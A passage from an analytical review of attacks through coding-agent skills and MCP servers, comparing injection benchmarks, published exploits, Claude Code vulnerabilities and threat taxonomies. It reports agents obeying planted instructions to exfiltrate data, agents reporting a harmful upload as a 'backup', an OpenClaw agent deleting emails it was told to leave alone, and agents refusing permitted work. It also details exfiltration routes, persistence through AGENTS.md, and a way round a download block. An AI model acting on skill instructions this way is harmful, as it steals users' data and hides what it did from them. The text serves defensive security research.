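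The code behind the tool can also change. A remote server that sends emails could start keeping copies of them without changing its name, description or response format. Comparing descriptions would not reveal this, and network limits could prevent it only by blocking the server entirely. Li and colleagues argue that later changes are more severe for skills than for MCP because no mechanism notifies the user when an installed skill changes. For remote servers, the opposite seems more plausible, because a suspicious user can compare a skill's files with an earlier copy but cannot see the code on someone else's server.

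Through Anthropic's "Skills over MCP", an operator could rewrite a skill's instructions as well as the server's tools, since both update with the server.

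## What can an active extension do?

A skill can be malicious from the start, or its author can make it malicious after approval. Once the agent loads it, its text can get the agent to take a harmful action, or its code can take the action directly. Attackers have used both methods to steal passwords, secret keys and source code. The methods differ in how much the model and the user can see, and in what remains in the logs.

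### Where an attack leaves a trace

Suppose the developer of pdf-processing wants a copy of every report the user opens. The developer could add an instruction to SKILL.md telling the agent to send each report to an outside address. The model reads that instruction in full, so it has a chance to refuse. If it complies, the agent uploads the report through a tool call, which the runtime can show to the user and record.

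The author could instead put the upload in extract.py, whose code the model does not normally read. A log of tool calls would then contain the command that starts the script, but not the files the script read or the server it contacted.

An extension can also bypass the model. If a SKILL.md file contains a shell command that Claude Code runs as the skill loads, the model's own defences against prompt injection cannot stop the command, as Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) points out.

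The table compares the three routes. Its entries are deductions from how runtimes work, and a particular runtime may show or record more.

| Route | What the model receives | What the user can see | What a log of tool calls contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in SKILL.md | The full instruction | The agent's actions, any prompts and the agent's summary | The harmful action, among the ordinary steps |
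| Bundled script | Usually only the script's output | The command that starts the script | The same command, but nothing the script did |
| Command that runs as the skill loads | Only the command's output | Possibly nothing | Possibly nothing, since the model made no tool call |

An attacker can also split the harm between text and code, so that neither needs to look fully malicious on its own. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, includes attacks in which the instructions make the agent prepare a file that a script then uses to do the damage.

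The evidence a theft leaves also depends on what is stolen. Passwords and keys are often stored in files at predictable locations. The Paperclip campaign collected cloud credentials, access tokens for package registries and keys for logging in to other machines. If the computer records file access, an investigator could see that a PDF tool had opened such files. Reading environment variables leaves no comparable record, and Li and colleagues note that these variables often hold the secrets of several services in one place. File records are less helpful when source code is stolen, because a coding agent has good reason to read a whole project, so the best evidence is where the data was sent.

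### A malicious upload presented as a backup

The first published demonstration came eight days after Anthropic released skills. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) took Anthropic's own skill for editing PowerPoint presentations and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

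The researchers then asked Claude Code to change a slide. Claude Code asked for permission to use the skill, then twice more to run Python commands. Whenever the prompt allowed it, the researchers approved the action and told Claude Code not to ask again. When the agent reached the backup script, also a Python command, Claude Code ran it without another prompt. The agent reported in its closing summary that it had made a backup.

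The user had approved Python commands for editing slides, and the runtime applied that approval to a Python script that sent the slides elsewhere. This is the consent gap within a single session. A user who approved each command separately would have seen one more prompt, but it would have mentioned only a backup script.

Schmotz and colleagues repeated the test in Claude's web version, where the sandbox blocked the upload because it allowed outgoing connections only to package managers. They then changed the skill so that the agent's reply contained a link whose address included a password from the last slide. If the user opened the link, their browser would send the password to the attacker. The sandbox's network limit did not control what the agent wrote or what the user clicked.

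The researchers demonstrated the attack with a single modified skill and gave no success rate. They found that it worked whether they put the instruction in the skill's description or its body, and that it did not need a separate script.

### Skill-Inject: how often agents comply

The same researchers and a colleague from Snyk then measured how often agents follow such instructions. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in its maker's own coding agent.

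The benchmark contains 23 skills and 202 pairs of a planted instruction and a realistic task. In 76 pairs, the instruction is an "obvious" attack that no agent should ever follow, such as deleting the whole file system or encrypting the user's files and sending the passwords to an attacker. In the other 126 pairs, the right response depends on the context. For example, copying each edited file to a central server is good practice in a company that uses the server, but theft if the server belongs to a stranger. Across both groups, data theft is the largest of eight attack categories, followed by manipulated output and backdoors.

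The researchers tested these contextual attacks with a system prompt that contained no relevant rule, permitted the action or warned against it. Without a rule, the agents carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the planted instructions. The paper's headline figure of "up to 80%" seems to come from this condition. That figure is a weak measure of failure, because an agent that makes a backup has not clearly done anything wrong if nobody has said which servers are allowed. Schmotz and colleagues acknowledge this and count only compliance despite a warning as a true security failure.

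The effect of warnings is clearest in a further test, with results averaged across three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Claude Opus 4.5). In half of that test, the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's description. The figures are the share of planted instructions that the agents carried out.

| Rule in the system prompt | Attack in the body only | Attack in the body and the description |
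|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Warns against the action | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Permits the action | 43.1% | 50.1% |

When the attack was in the body, a warning cut compliance by almost half. The agents still complied with 26% of forbidden actions (second row) and only 43% of permitted ones (third row), whereas an agent that applied the rules perfectly would score 0% and 100%. Permission did not increase compliance, so the agents were also refusing legitimate work. With the extra sentence in the description, the gap between forbidden and permitted actions shrank from 17 points to about 6.

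The description loads first, so it may make the planted action look like a normal part of the skill. A reviewer who reads the body carefully but skims the description could miss the more influential text. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the paper reports an average gain of 10.6 points in its prose and 14.1 in its table.

The obvious attacks are a better test of safety because refusing is always correct. The next table shows the success rate in a single run and the share of attacks that worked at least once when tried at five positions in the same file.

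| Model | One run | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The two columns use different sets of attacks and different judges, which is why Haiku's rate appears to fall with more attempts. The increases for Sonnet and GPT-5.2 are still large enough to suggest that a single run understates the danger. An attacker who uploads dozens of near-identical skills, as in the ClawHavoc campaign, gets repeated attempts with little effort. Changing the user's request made no statistically significant difference.

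Capability didn't predict safety in this test. Haiku, the smallest Anthropic model tested, resisted more often than the larger Sonnet, and GPT-5.2 resisted far more often than its programming version. But a low attack success rate does not always mean the model recognised the attack, because the agent may never have reached the malicious text. *SkillHarm* (2026), another benchmark of poisoned skills, separates these cases by counting explicit refusals and by calculating a second success rate for only the runs in which the agent used the harmful file.

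Attacks through bundled scripts succeeded more often than plain instructions, in 71.8% of contextual cases against 53.8%, and in 62.8% of obvious cases against 53.7%. In many runs, the model did not inspect the script first. (The paper's text puts the average difference at over 30 points, but its own figures give 18 and 9.)

Guo and colleagues, using a different method, also found that malicious code worked more reliably than malicious instructions. They generated malicious skills automatically, ran each one with a real coding agent in a sealed environment, and kept those whose harmful behaviour occurred. That happened for 94.5% of the skills with malicious code and 75.8% of those with malicious instructions. The generator used the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones, so these figures are not ordinary success rates.

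Two inconsistencies in the Skill-Inject paper make its results hard to interpret precisely. The paper lists 76 obvious and 126 contextual pairs but reports results for 82 obvious injections and 139 contextual pairs. It also describes the warning once as a rule that forbids the specific action and once as a general caution that skills may contain malicious instructions. Disobeying the specific rule would be a more serious failure than ignoring the general caution.

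### Automated attacks and newer models

Skill-Inject used handwritten attacks. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to rewrite a skill repeatedly until the agent ran a harmful script hidden in the package. In a test of 100 real ClawHub skills in Claude Code, the agent ran the script in an average of 80.7% of cases across four models, ranging from 47.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.2% with GLM-4.7. The average in OpenClaw was 80.5%.

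The researchers also tested six newer models on 30 of the skills. Four ran the script in 74–96% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran it in about 29%. Choosing either of those two would therefore prevent many of these attacks, but 29% is still high when the script could steal a user's passwords.

In these figures, an attack counts as a success as soon as the script starts. What the script can then do depends on the sandbox, the network and the user's permissions. SkillJect's skills were also refined through trials on the model under attack. When Jia and colleagues prepared the skills on GLM-4.7 and used them unchanged on Sonnet 4.6, the success rate fell from 47.0% to 35.8%. An attacker who did not know which model the victims used would have a success rate closer to the lower figure.

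Simple attacks did much worse. None of the ten models complied when the researchers wrote malicious commands openly into SKILL.md. The agents also rejected or ignored most of the harmful instructions in malicious skills collected from public sources. The high rates in these experiments therefore apply to carefully prepared skills, and a typical malicious skill that relies on instructions may fail.

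A model that resists instructions on a web page may still follow malicious ones in a skill. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, a 2026 comparison of browser and coding agents, found that handwritten attacks never succeeded in 140 browser runs. The same models could fail when the attack came in a skill file, and such skills had high success rates on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One plausible reason is that models learn not to follow commands in retrieved text, while a skill consists of commands they are supposed to follow.

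Indirect injection seems to succeed less often than injection through skills. In *INFUSE* (2026), a general test of agents, a language-model judge classed 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, and automatic checks classed 15.4%. GPT-5 failed more often (26.3%) than the later GPT-5.4 (12.6%), but the small GPT-5-Nano failed less often than both (8.4%). The tasks and attacks differ from those in Skill-Inject, so the gap between the two benchmarks does not measure how much more dangerous skills are.

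*One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) tested models released since mid-2026 on five kinds of harm, including disclosure, tampering and deletion. On tasks from Skill-Inject, Claude Haiku 5.5 caused the intended harm in 67–84% of cases, depending on the kind, and GPT-6 Luna in 79–88%. Both models also completed the user's own task more than 90% of the time, so most users would have had little reason to look for a problem. On another set of tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash caused the intended harm in 67–76% of cases.

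Haiku 5.5's rates are far above the 8.5% that Haiku 4.5 recorded on the obvious attacks in Skill-Inject. This does not prove that the newer model is less safe, because the attack method was different. The results do show that the problem persists in newer models, but they are little guide to how a flagship would behave, because the models tested are not their makers' strongest.

### Mitiga's demonstration and the empty audit log

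Mitiga Labs' *007 - License to SKILL* describes a skill that steals an entire software project. The stated purpose of the skill, which Li and colleagues date to February 2026, was to write tests. It also instructed the agent to work silently and copy the project to a public repository that stood in for an attacker's.

On the first run, Cursor did not follow all the instructions. At the researchers' request, it then helped make the skill quieter and less dependent on the user. In a later run, the agent wrote useful tests, uploaded all the project's files and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code into a repository. It then summarized the completed work for the user.

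The process took four user interactions. Mitiga Labs does not explain what they were, so it is unclear whether the user ever approved the upload. Mitiga Labs also writes in its closing summary that there were "no prompts", which is hard to reconcile with four interactions unless none of them was a request for permission. The attack needed little input from the user, but it did need some.

After two runs, Cursor's skill-audit.log was empty, so an administrator who checked only that file would have seen no sign of the attack. The researchers confirmed that it had worked by checking GitHub, where the stolen project appeared as a new branch and an open pull request under the name Cursor Agent. Mitiga does not say which events the log should contain, so the file could have been empty because the log covers few events, rather than because the attack erased its traces.

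Li and colleagues conclude that recording an agent's actions is not enough if each action looks normal, and that an investigator also needs to know which files and addresses the skill was supposed to use. The point is sound, but this experiment does not test it, because the log recorded no actions. For source code, a company can already compare an upload's destination with a list of its own repositories. A network record of uploads to any other repository could reveal the theft without a declaration from the skill's author.

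Li and colleagues also say that Mitiga published the skill on skills.sh and inflated its popularity. According to Mitiga, its researchers loaded the skill into Cursor themselves, and the publication and automated accounts were part of a hypothetical attack. This also weakens the evidence for ranking manipulation (T1.2), because Li and colleagues treat those accounts as something Mitiga observed.

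A later Mitiga Labs report, *PromptLogger*, describes six cases from public repositories in which instruction files recorded a coding agent's prompts, responses and access tokens and sent them out, often without leaving an entry in an audit log. These cases are closer to real use, but a file's presence in a public repository does not show that anyone fell victim to it.

### Changes that survive the skill's removal

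Deleting a skill's folder removes its instructions and scripts but leaves any changes the skill made elsewhere. In every session, many coding agents read a file of standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A malicious pdf-processing skill could make the agent add to that file an instruction to send a copy of each finished document to an outside address. The agent would keep reading this instruction after the user had deleted the skill, even in sessions that had nothing to do with PDFs.

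The model cannot reliably tell whether the user or a skill wrote the line, and the user would have to open the file to find it. In the log of the original session, the change could look like an ordinary edit. The logs of later sessions would contain the uploads but nothing linking them to pdf-processing, so an investigator who looked only at the day of a theft might never identify the skill.

Li and colleagues call this memory file poisoning (T6.1). SafeDep lists the same threat, and Snyk advises users to check their instruction files after installing an untrusted skill. As evidence, Li and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and colleagues, which showed that malicious entries in an agent's knowledge base can influence many later sessions. The agents in those experiments search for relevant entries, whereas a coding agent loads its instruction file automatically.

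*SkillHarm* tests skills for delayed effects. For some attacks, it gives the agent two tasks in a row and checks for damage only after the second. A test that ended with the first task would wrongly count such a skill as harmless. Delayed damage includes more than damage after removal, since a skill may still be installed during the second task.

A skill can also alter the agent's settings, which Li and colleagues call configuration injection (T6.2). Settings can determine which commands run automatically, which actions need approval and which server receives the agent's requests. They are a more dependable target than an instruction file because the runtime applies them directly, without relying on the model to follow them. A few of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected targeted these controls instead of the computer the agent runs on.

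### The Claude Code vulnerabilities

The best-documented evidence on settings concerns Claude Code. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a Check Point report, examined what happened when someone opened a project containing malicious settings. Claude Code stores some settings inside the project, so colleagues who download the project also get those settings. Anyone allowed to change the project's files could therefore change how Claude Code behaved on their colleagues' computers.

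The researchers found three weaknesses:

| Weakness | What happened | Timing | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Commands in the project's settings ran on the user's computer | After the user accepted the trust dialog, with no further prompt | A clearer warning, completed on 26 August 2025 |
| Automatic approval of MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | The commands that start those servers ran on the user's computer | Before the user answered the dialog | Servers wait for the user's approval (22 September 2025) |
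| Redirected requests (CVE-2026-21852) | Claude Code sent the user's secret API key to an attacker's server | Before the user answered the dialog | No requests until the user accepts the dialog (28 December 2025) |

A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. In the researchers' test, a hook opened the computer's calculator as soon as they accepted the trust dialog. The dialog misled users about what they were approving, because it said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which suggested that another request would follow. Li and colleagues say that hooks ran before any dialog appeared, but Donenfeld and Vanunu's account contradicts this.

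The MCP weakness did bypass consent. A project can list MCP servers for Claude Code to start, and its settings could also approve those servers in advance. When the researchers opened such a project, the calculator appeared on top of the consent dialog before they had answered it, so clicking "no" would not have prevented the code from running. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a public record of the flaw, confirms that code could run before the user accepted the dialog. It rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 and lists version 1.0.111 as the first safe version.

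In the third case, a setting made Claude Code send its requests to the attacker's server instead of Anthropic's. Each request included the user's API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* confirms the leak in Claude Code versions before 2.0.65. An attacker could use the key to spend the victim's credit with Anthropic and, in a shared workspace, to access files that colleagues had uploaded. Anthropic's system blocked direct downloads of these files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which they could download.

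These attacks began with a malicious project and did not involve a skill. Li and colleagues include them because they show what an attacker can do by controlling the settings, and a skill that can write files might be able to make the same changes. That is an inference, but it matters because the fixes protect users who open a project they have not yet trusted. If a skill changed the settings of a project the user already trusted, the user would already have answered the dialog, and Donenfeld and Vanunu do not describe a fix that asks again after such a change.

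GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records a later flaw that also let Claude Code run a project's code before the user accepted the trust dialog, this time through the configuration of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. Anthropic has fixed that flaw too, but each fix closed only one path. A coding agent reads many kinds of project file as it starts, and any of them may contain commands.

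Mitiga says malicious settings have also appeared outside the laboratory. In a press release on Business Wire, the company reports that it scanned more than 50,000 AI instruction files in over 7,000 public repositories and found settings that redirected Claude's traffic to attackers. It also mentions a hook that ran at the start of every session and sent local credentials to an attacker. Mitiga sells security products, and its claims need independent confirmation before anyone can estimate how common such settings are.

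### Can an attack spread to other agents?

No one has documented an attack that spread from one agent to another through a skill, so this threat is inferred from other settings. For example, one agent might use a malicious pdf-processing skill to summarise invoices that a second agent pays. In principle, the skill could make the first agent add an instruction to its summary, telling the second to pay a different account. If the second agent obeys, the attacker gets the company's money through an agent that never installed the skill. If the instruction also tells each agent to pass it on, it could spread to more agents.

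For the attack to succeed, the instruction would have to remain in the summary, the second agent would have to treat it as a command, and that agent's runtime would have to allow the payment without a person's approval. If these conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the attack would succeed one time in eight. The real chances could be much higher or lower, and the experiments with single agents do not measure them.

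An attack could spread more simply through shared files, without any agent having to message another. If a skill changes a project's AGENTS.md and the user uploads the change with the rest of their work, every colleague who downloads the project receives it. Their agents would then read the same malicious line at the start of each session. This too is an inference about skills, but the same ordinary sharing of project files made the attacks on Claude Code possible.

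## How do other taxonomies divide the threats?

The taxonomy by Li and colleagues sorts attacks mainly by the route they take. Other schemes start with the attacker, flaws in a skill's files, the harm a malicious skill does, or the risks an organisation has to manage. The choice affects what counts as a threat. A skill with too much access but no malicious purpose is a vulnerability in one scheme, an organisational risk in another and an ordinary benign skill in a third.

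### Attackers and flaws

Hou and colleagues, who described the "rug pull", sort threats to MCP servers by who or what causes them. Their sixteen scenarios fall into four groups: malicious developers, outside attackers, malicious users and security flaws. They attribute rug pulls to malicious developers and indirect prompt injection to outside attackers. Sorting by cause suits MCP because the operator of a remote server keeps control of it after the user connects, but it is harder when the cause is unknown. If a trusted server starts stealing emails, the user cannot tell whether the operator has turned dishonest or an intruder has obtained the password.

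Liu and colleagues start from the skill's files instead. Their January 2026 study, which Li and colleagues summarise, scanned public skills for fourteen vulnerability patterns in four categories: prompt injection, data exfiltration, privilege escalation (gaining more access than intended) and supply chain risks. The patterns include excessive permissions, under privilege escalation, and fetching an external script, under supply chain risks.

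A vulnerability in this sense is a weakness that someone could exploit, so applying the scheme doesn't require knowing the author's intentions. The categories overlap. An instruction to send a password file to a stranger counts as both prompt injection, because of its method, and data exfiltration, because of its result. Adding up the four categories would therefore overcount the vulnerable skills.

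### What a malicious skill does

Guo and colleagues label each malicious skill in MalSkillBench, their collection for testing detectors, by what carries the attack, what the attack does and where it appears in the skill.

For what the attack does, there are fifteen behaviours. The first nine (B1–B9) come from research on malicious software packages:

- data exfiltration, credential theft and running code from elsewhere
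- installing malware, and persistence, meaning changes that restart the malware later
- a reverse shell, which gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine
- ransomware, resource abuse such as mining cryptocurrency, and privilege escalation

The other six (B10–B15) come from research on prompt injection and target the agent's control over its own work. They are role hijack, safety bypass, instruction override, leaking the system prompt, goal hijacking and content manipulation. Suppose the pdf-processing skill contained an instruction to report false totals from an invoice. The skill would steal nothing and run no harmful program, so a list of malware behaviours would not cover it, but in this taxonomy it counts as content manipulation (B15).

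The number of possible combinations follows from the definitions:

| What carries the attack | Behaviours | Ways to place it in the skill | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Instructions | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| Instructions and code together | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Total | | | 108 |

Guo and colleagues call the three dimensions orthogonal, but they pair the six agent-control behaviours only with instructions, because these behaviours target the agent's reasoning. A bundled script could also influence that reasoning by adding a line to AGENTS.md, which the agent would read in its next session. None of the 108 combinations covers code that takes control of the agent in this way. Persistence (B5) is the nearest behaviour, but its definition lists the computer's startup and scheduling files, not the agent's instructions.

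The label "prompt injection" causes a bigger problem. The researchers illustrate prompt injection with a real skill called google-workspace, whose prerequisites tell the agent to download and run a program called openclaw-agent. They also report that 86.3% of the 703 malicious skills they collected from public sources declare a false prerequisite, often a variant of openclaw-agent. Yet they describe prompt injection as nearly absent from the same collection. These statements can both be true only if the researchers classify most false prerequisites as something else. If they classified them as prompt injection, as they do with google-workspace, it would be the most common attack in the collection.

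### Organisational risks and system failures

OWASP is a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common security flaws in software. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) applies that format to skills. The current version, 1.0, dates from 17 August 2026, according to Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained*, a guide by a security company whose researchers helped review the list. It has ten entries in four groups:

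| Entry | Title | What goes wrong | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST01 | Malicious Skills | Someone publishes a skill that is hostile on purpose | Sourcing |
| AST02 | Supply Chain Compromise | Registries cannot prove where a skill or its packages came from | Sourcing |
| AST03 | Over-Privileged Skills | A skill has more access than its job requires | Execution |
| AST04 | Insecure Metadata | A skill's header gives a false name, publisher or set of permissions | Sourcing |
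| AST05 | Untrusted External Instructions | A skill sends the agent to outside text that can change after review | Execution |
| AST06 | Weak Isolation | Skills run with the agent's full access because the sandbox is missing or off | Execution |
| AST07 | Update Drift | Users miss security fixes, or automatic updates bring in harmful changes | Governance |
| AST08 | Poor Scanning | Scanners miss attacks that mix prose and code | Governance |
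| AST09 | No Governance | An organisation has no inventory of its skills, no approval process and no way to withdraw one | Governance |
| AST10 | Cross-Platform Reuse | Security information disappears when a skill moves to another runtime | On its own |

The ten risks include both attacks and missing defences. Malicious Skills requires an attacker, whereas Poor Scanning and No Governance do no harm by themselves. An organisation can act on those two, so they belong on a list of risks, but they cannot be used to classify attacks.

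The meaning of AST05 depends on the version. In version 0.5, from June 2026, the entry was Unsafe Deserialization, which covered flaws in the software that reads a skill's header and settings. Such a flaw could let a malicious file run code as soon as the agent loaded it. The version numbers are also confusing, because OWASP (2026) had already labelled a March edition "1.0", which also had the old entry. Citations of AST05 therefore need to include the date.

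Replacing Unsafe Deserialization made sense, because OWASP had used the same misspelled software package as an example of both that entry and Supply Chain Compromise. In version 1.0, a flaw in the software that reads a skill fits best under Insecure Metadata, because Adversa AI says that entry covers headers that the agent processes before the user does anything.

Version 0.5 rated two entries critical, four high and four medium. Version 1.0 has no ratings, because OWASP is waiting for a new scoring system due at the end of 2026. The entries are numbered in the order of a skill's path from author to user, so AST01 is not necessarily the most urgent. Adversa AI calls malicious skills the wrong place to start, citing nine incidents with coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026, none of which involved a malicious skill. The company chose the incidents itself, and they evidently don't include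 the Paperclip campaign of July 2026, in which skills made agents run a password stealer.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) covers agent systems in general. It adds seven failure modes to a list from April 2025, after a year in which the company's testers attacked working systems. Two of the seven directly concern extensions. In Agentic Supply Chain Compromise, a third-party component changes the agent's behaviour through natural-language instructions. MCP / Plugin Abuse covers weaknesses in the protocols, such as those that let a malicious server override the behaviour of a trusted one. The supply chain mode is too narrow for skills, because Microsoft defines it by contrast with malicious code and a skill can contain both such instructions and malicious code.

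### Two skills that are hard to classify

Suppose every file in pdf-processing is clean, but SKILL.md sends the agent to an online guide for filling in tax forms. Months later, someone edits the guide to instruct agents to upload each finished form to an outside address. AIR's experiment with a changing web page worked much the same way.

In the other case, nobody has bad intentions. To spare users a prompt for each extraction, pdf-processing's author lists the shell tool in allowed-tools without restrictions, which also pre-approves every other shell command. The table's classifications of both cases are deductions from each scheme's definitions, not the schemes' own examples.

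| Scheme | Clean skill, hostile web page | Honest skill, too much access |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Indirect injection (T3.2) | Consent gap (T2.1), though nobody has attacked |
| Hou and colleagues | Rug pull if the developer changed the page; indirect injection if an outsider did | Closest to security flaws |
| Liu and colleagues | Closest to supply chain risks | Privilege escalation |
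| Guo and colleagues | Data exfiltration (B1), but no label for where the attack is | No place; the skill is benign |
| Top 10, version 1.0 | Untrusted External Instructions (AST05) | Over-Privileged Skills (AST03) |
| Microsoft | Closest to Agentic Supply Chain Compromise | None of the seven new modes |

Version 1.0 of the Top 10 handles the changing web page best, through a new entry. The closest entry in version 0.5, Update Drift, dealt with new versions of the skill, but here the skill never changes. If the author planned the switch from the beginning, Malicious Skills also applies because the skill was hostile on purpose, but nothing in the skill's files would reveal that intent.

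Guo and colleagues define prompt injection as harmful instructions in SKILL.md and code injection as harmful code in the package. The tax-form skill contains neither, so their scheme has a label for the harm but not for the attack's position. A benchmark that follows these definitions strictly will leave such skills out, and a detector could score well on it without checking an outside page.

The theft of the tax forms also exposes a gap in the taxonomy by Li and colleagues. The theft falls under data exfiltration (T5), but that category's three scenarios cover only credentials, environment variables and source code. None covers ordinary documents, which may be the most valuable files on an office worker's computer.

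The schemes differ more sharply on the honest skill. Liu and colleagues count it as vulnerable, while Guo and colleagues classify it as benign. A scanner that warned users about the skill's shell access would be correct under the first scheme but would raise a false alarm under the second. Because a count of vulnerable skills can include honest ones, it is a poor estimate of how many skills are malicious.

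If an invoice then tells the agent to delete a folder and the agent obeys, Li and colleagues would class the attack as indirect injection, since a third party wrote the invoice. Under the Top 10, the problem would still be the excessive access. OWASP gives a similar example, in which an injected instruction causes a database skill with administrator rights to wipe a company's data. Both labels are correct, because the injection triggers the attack and the excessive access allows it to do so much damage.

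OWASP also includes an accident with no attacker under Over-Privileged Skills. Summer Yue, of Meta AI, asked OpenClaw to review an email inbox without taking any action, and the agent deleted large numbers of emails. Li and colleagues exclude such mistakes from their taxonomy. The example fits poorly in a list about skills, because OWASP does not mention a skill that caused the deletions.

### One event under several labels

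In version 0.5, OWASP cites the ClawHavoc campaign as evidence for three of the ten entries. It appears under Malicious Skills for the harmful uploads, under Supply Chain Compromise for ClawHub's lack of scanning, and under Unsafe Deserialization for how the malware arrived. Two of the fake brand names listed under Malicious Skills, a Solana wallet tracker and a Polymarket trader, also appear under Insecure Metadata. OWASP also cites one of the Claude Code vulnerabilities (CVE-2025-59536) under both Supply Chain Compromise and Update Drift.

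This repetition is useful in a checklist because several defences failed during ClawHavoc, and an organisation that fixed only one would remain exposed through the others. But it would inflate statistics by counting one campaign as three or four. An analyst can avoid this by counting each event once and recording its labels separately.

Automated tools can also give one finding several labels. Xygeni's *Skill / agent instruction surface*, a security company's description of one of its detectors, assigns each finding to AST01, AST05 and one entry in each of two other OWASP lists, so a dashboard sorted by these entries could show the same finding four times. The AST05 label is also doubtful, because the description concerns harmful instructions inside a skill's own files, whereas AST05 concerns text outside them.

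The lists also overlap. OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agents, and Adversa AI points out that seven of the ten skill entries refer to the supply chain entry in that list. OWASP also maps the skill risks to MAESTRO, a threat model from the Cloud Security Alliance that divides agent systems into seven layers. Each of the first seven risks maps to the "Security & Compliance" layer, so that layer does little to distinguish them. In Microsoft's scheme, a poisoned tool description from a public registry fits both of the failure modes that concern extensions.

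### Which scheme suits which user?

A marketplace reviewer has the skill's files and some information about the publisher. Liu and colleagues' patterns fit this work best because the reviewer can look for most of them without knowing who wrote the skill or what will happen later. Insecure Metadata adds a check on whether the stated name and publisher are genuine. The reviewer needs to decide separately about any external link, because the linked page can change.

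For someone designing a runtime, Li and colleagues' annotations for origin and remedy are more useful than their categories, because the other schemes do not separate a runtime's weaknesses from the format's. Microsoft's list is also useful to a designer, because getting around human approval was the weakness its testers exploited most consistently. Microsoft says they did this partly by wearing users down with requests and partly by splitting a harmful action into harmless-looking steps. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot check how often this worked.

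For an incident responder, who needs to know what to undo, Guo and colleagues' classification by behaviour is the most practical. Credential theft requires replacing passwords and keys, persistence requires searching for programs that restart themselves, and ransomware requires restoring from backups. The responder also needs the third layer of Li and colleagues' taxonomy, which covers the agent's own instruction and settings files. Hou and colleagues' attacker types become useful once the investigation has established who was responsible.

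Researchers measuring the problem need labels that two people would apply the same way. Guo and colleagues' scheme comes closest for skills that the researchers generated themselves, because they chose the labels before making each skill. It is less dependable for skills found in public, as google-workspace shows. A survey of weaknesses needs a scheme like Liu and colleagues', and its results should stay separate from any count of malicious skills.

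The Top 10 is most useful to an organisation's security managers. Under OWASP's March edition, security teams should assess their current position and introduce controls, skill developers should sign and test their skills, and platform developers should run skills in a sandbox by default. A company cannot remove a malicious skill if it does not know that an employee installed it. The attack taxonomies leave out this problem, which the Top 10 calls No Governance.

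### A comparison scored by its own authors

In a table, Li and colleagues also compare their taxonomy's coverage with that of concurrent studies, scoring the rival schemes themselves. The table is weak evidence that one taxonomy is more complete than another, because they chose what counts as coverage, and a scheme built for a different purpose will have gaps wherever its purpose differs.

In the other direction, only three of the ten OWASP entries have a clear counterpart among the nineteen scenarios: Malicious Skills, Supply Chain Compromise and Untrusted External Instructions. Update Drift, Over-Privileged Skills, Insecure Metadata and Cross-Platform Reuse have partial counterparts, because they extend beyond the scenarios they resemble. Update Drift, for example, includes security fixes that users never install, whereas post-installation modification (T2.2) covers only changes to the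 skill. Weak Isolation, Poor Scanning and No Governance have no scenario of their own.

Li and colleagues' taxonomy would look incomplete by this measure, but that judgment would be just as unfair, because the taxonomy classifies attacks and a missing inventory is not an attack. The paper does discuss isolation, but as a property of runtimes. The Top 10 also has gaps. None of its entries is specifically about harmful instructions that pass from one agent to another, while Li and colleagues and Microsoft both have a category for attacks between agents.

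Li and colleagues also say that earlier work examined the security of skills only in fragments, with no account connecting them. This overstates the gap in scope, because the OWASP list already covered everything from writing a skill to governing its use, with remedies for each risk. The criticism is fairer when applied to causes, since OWASP does not systematically separate problems in the skill format from those in particular runtimes, and readers therefore cannot tell who would have to fix what.

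## How common are malicious extensions?

Published estimates for skills range from less than 1% to almost half. Much of the spread arises because studies count different things but describe them in similar words. The pdf-processing skill illustrates four of the things they count. If it can run extract.py on the user's computer, it has a broad capability, as does every benign copy. If the script also downloads a package without specifying an exact version, the skill has a vulnerability pattern, a weakness that someone could exploit. If a scanner detects the download and flags the skill, it counts as suspicious. It counts as confirmed malicious only if someone has examined the evidence and concluded that it was designed to harm users.

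### Capability and malice in one sample

Pandey and colleagues measured capability and signs of malice in the same 6,309 skills, so their figures are easy to compare. They scanned 3,947 listings from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub in July and August 2026. They used a language model to read every file, list what each skill could do, and then score it separately for how much it exposed the user and for signs of malicious intent. They also ran all but three skills in a sandbox.

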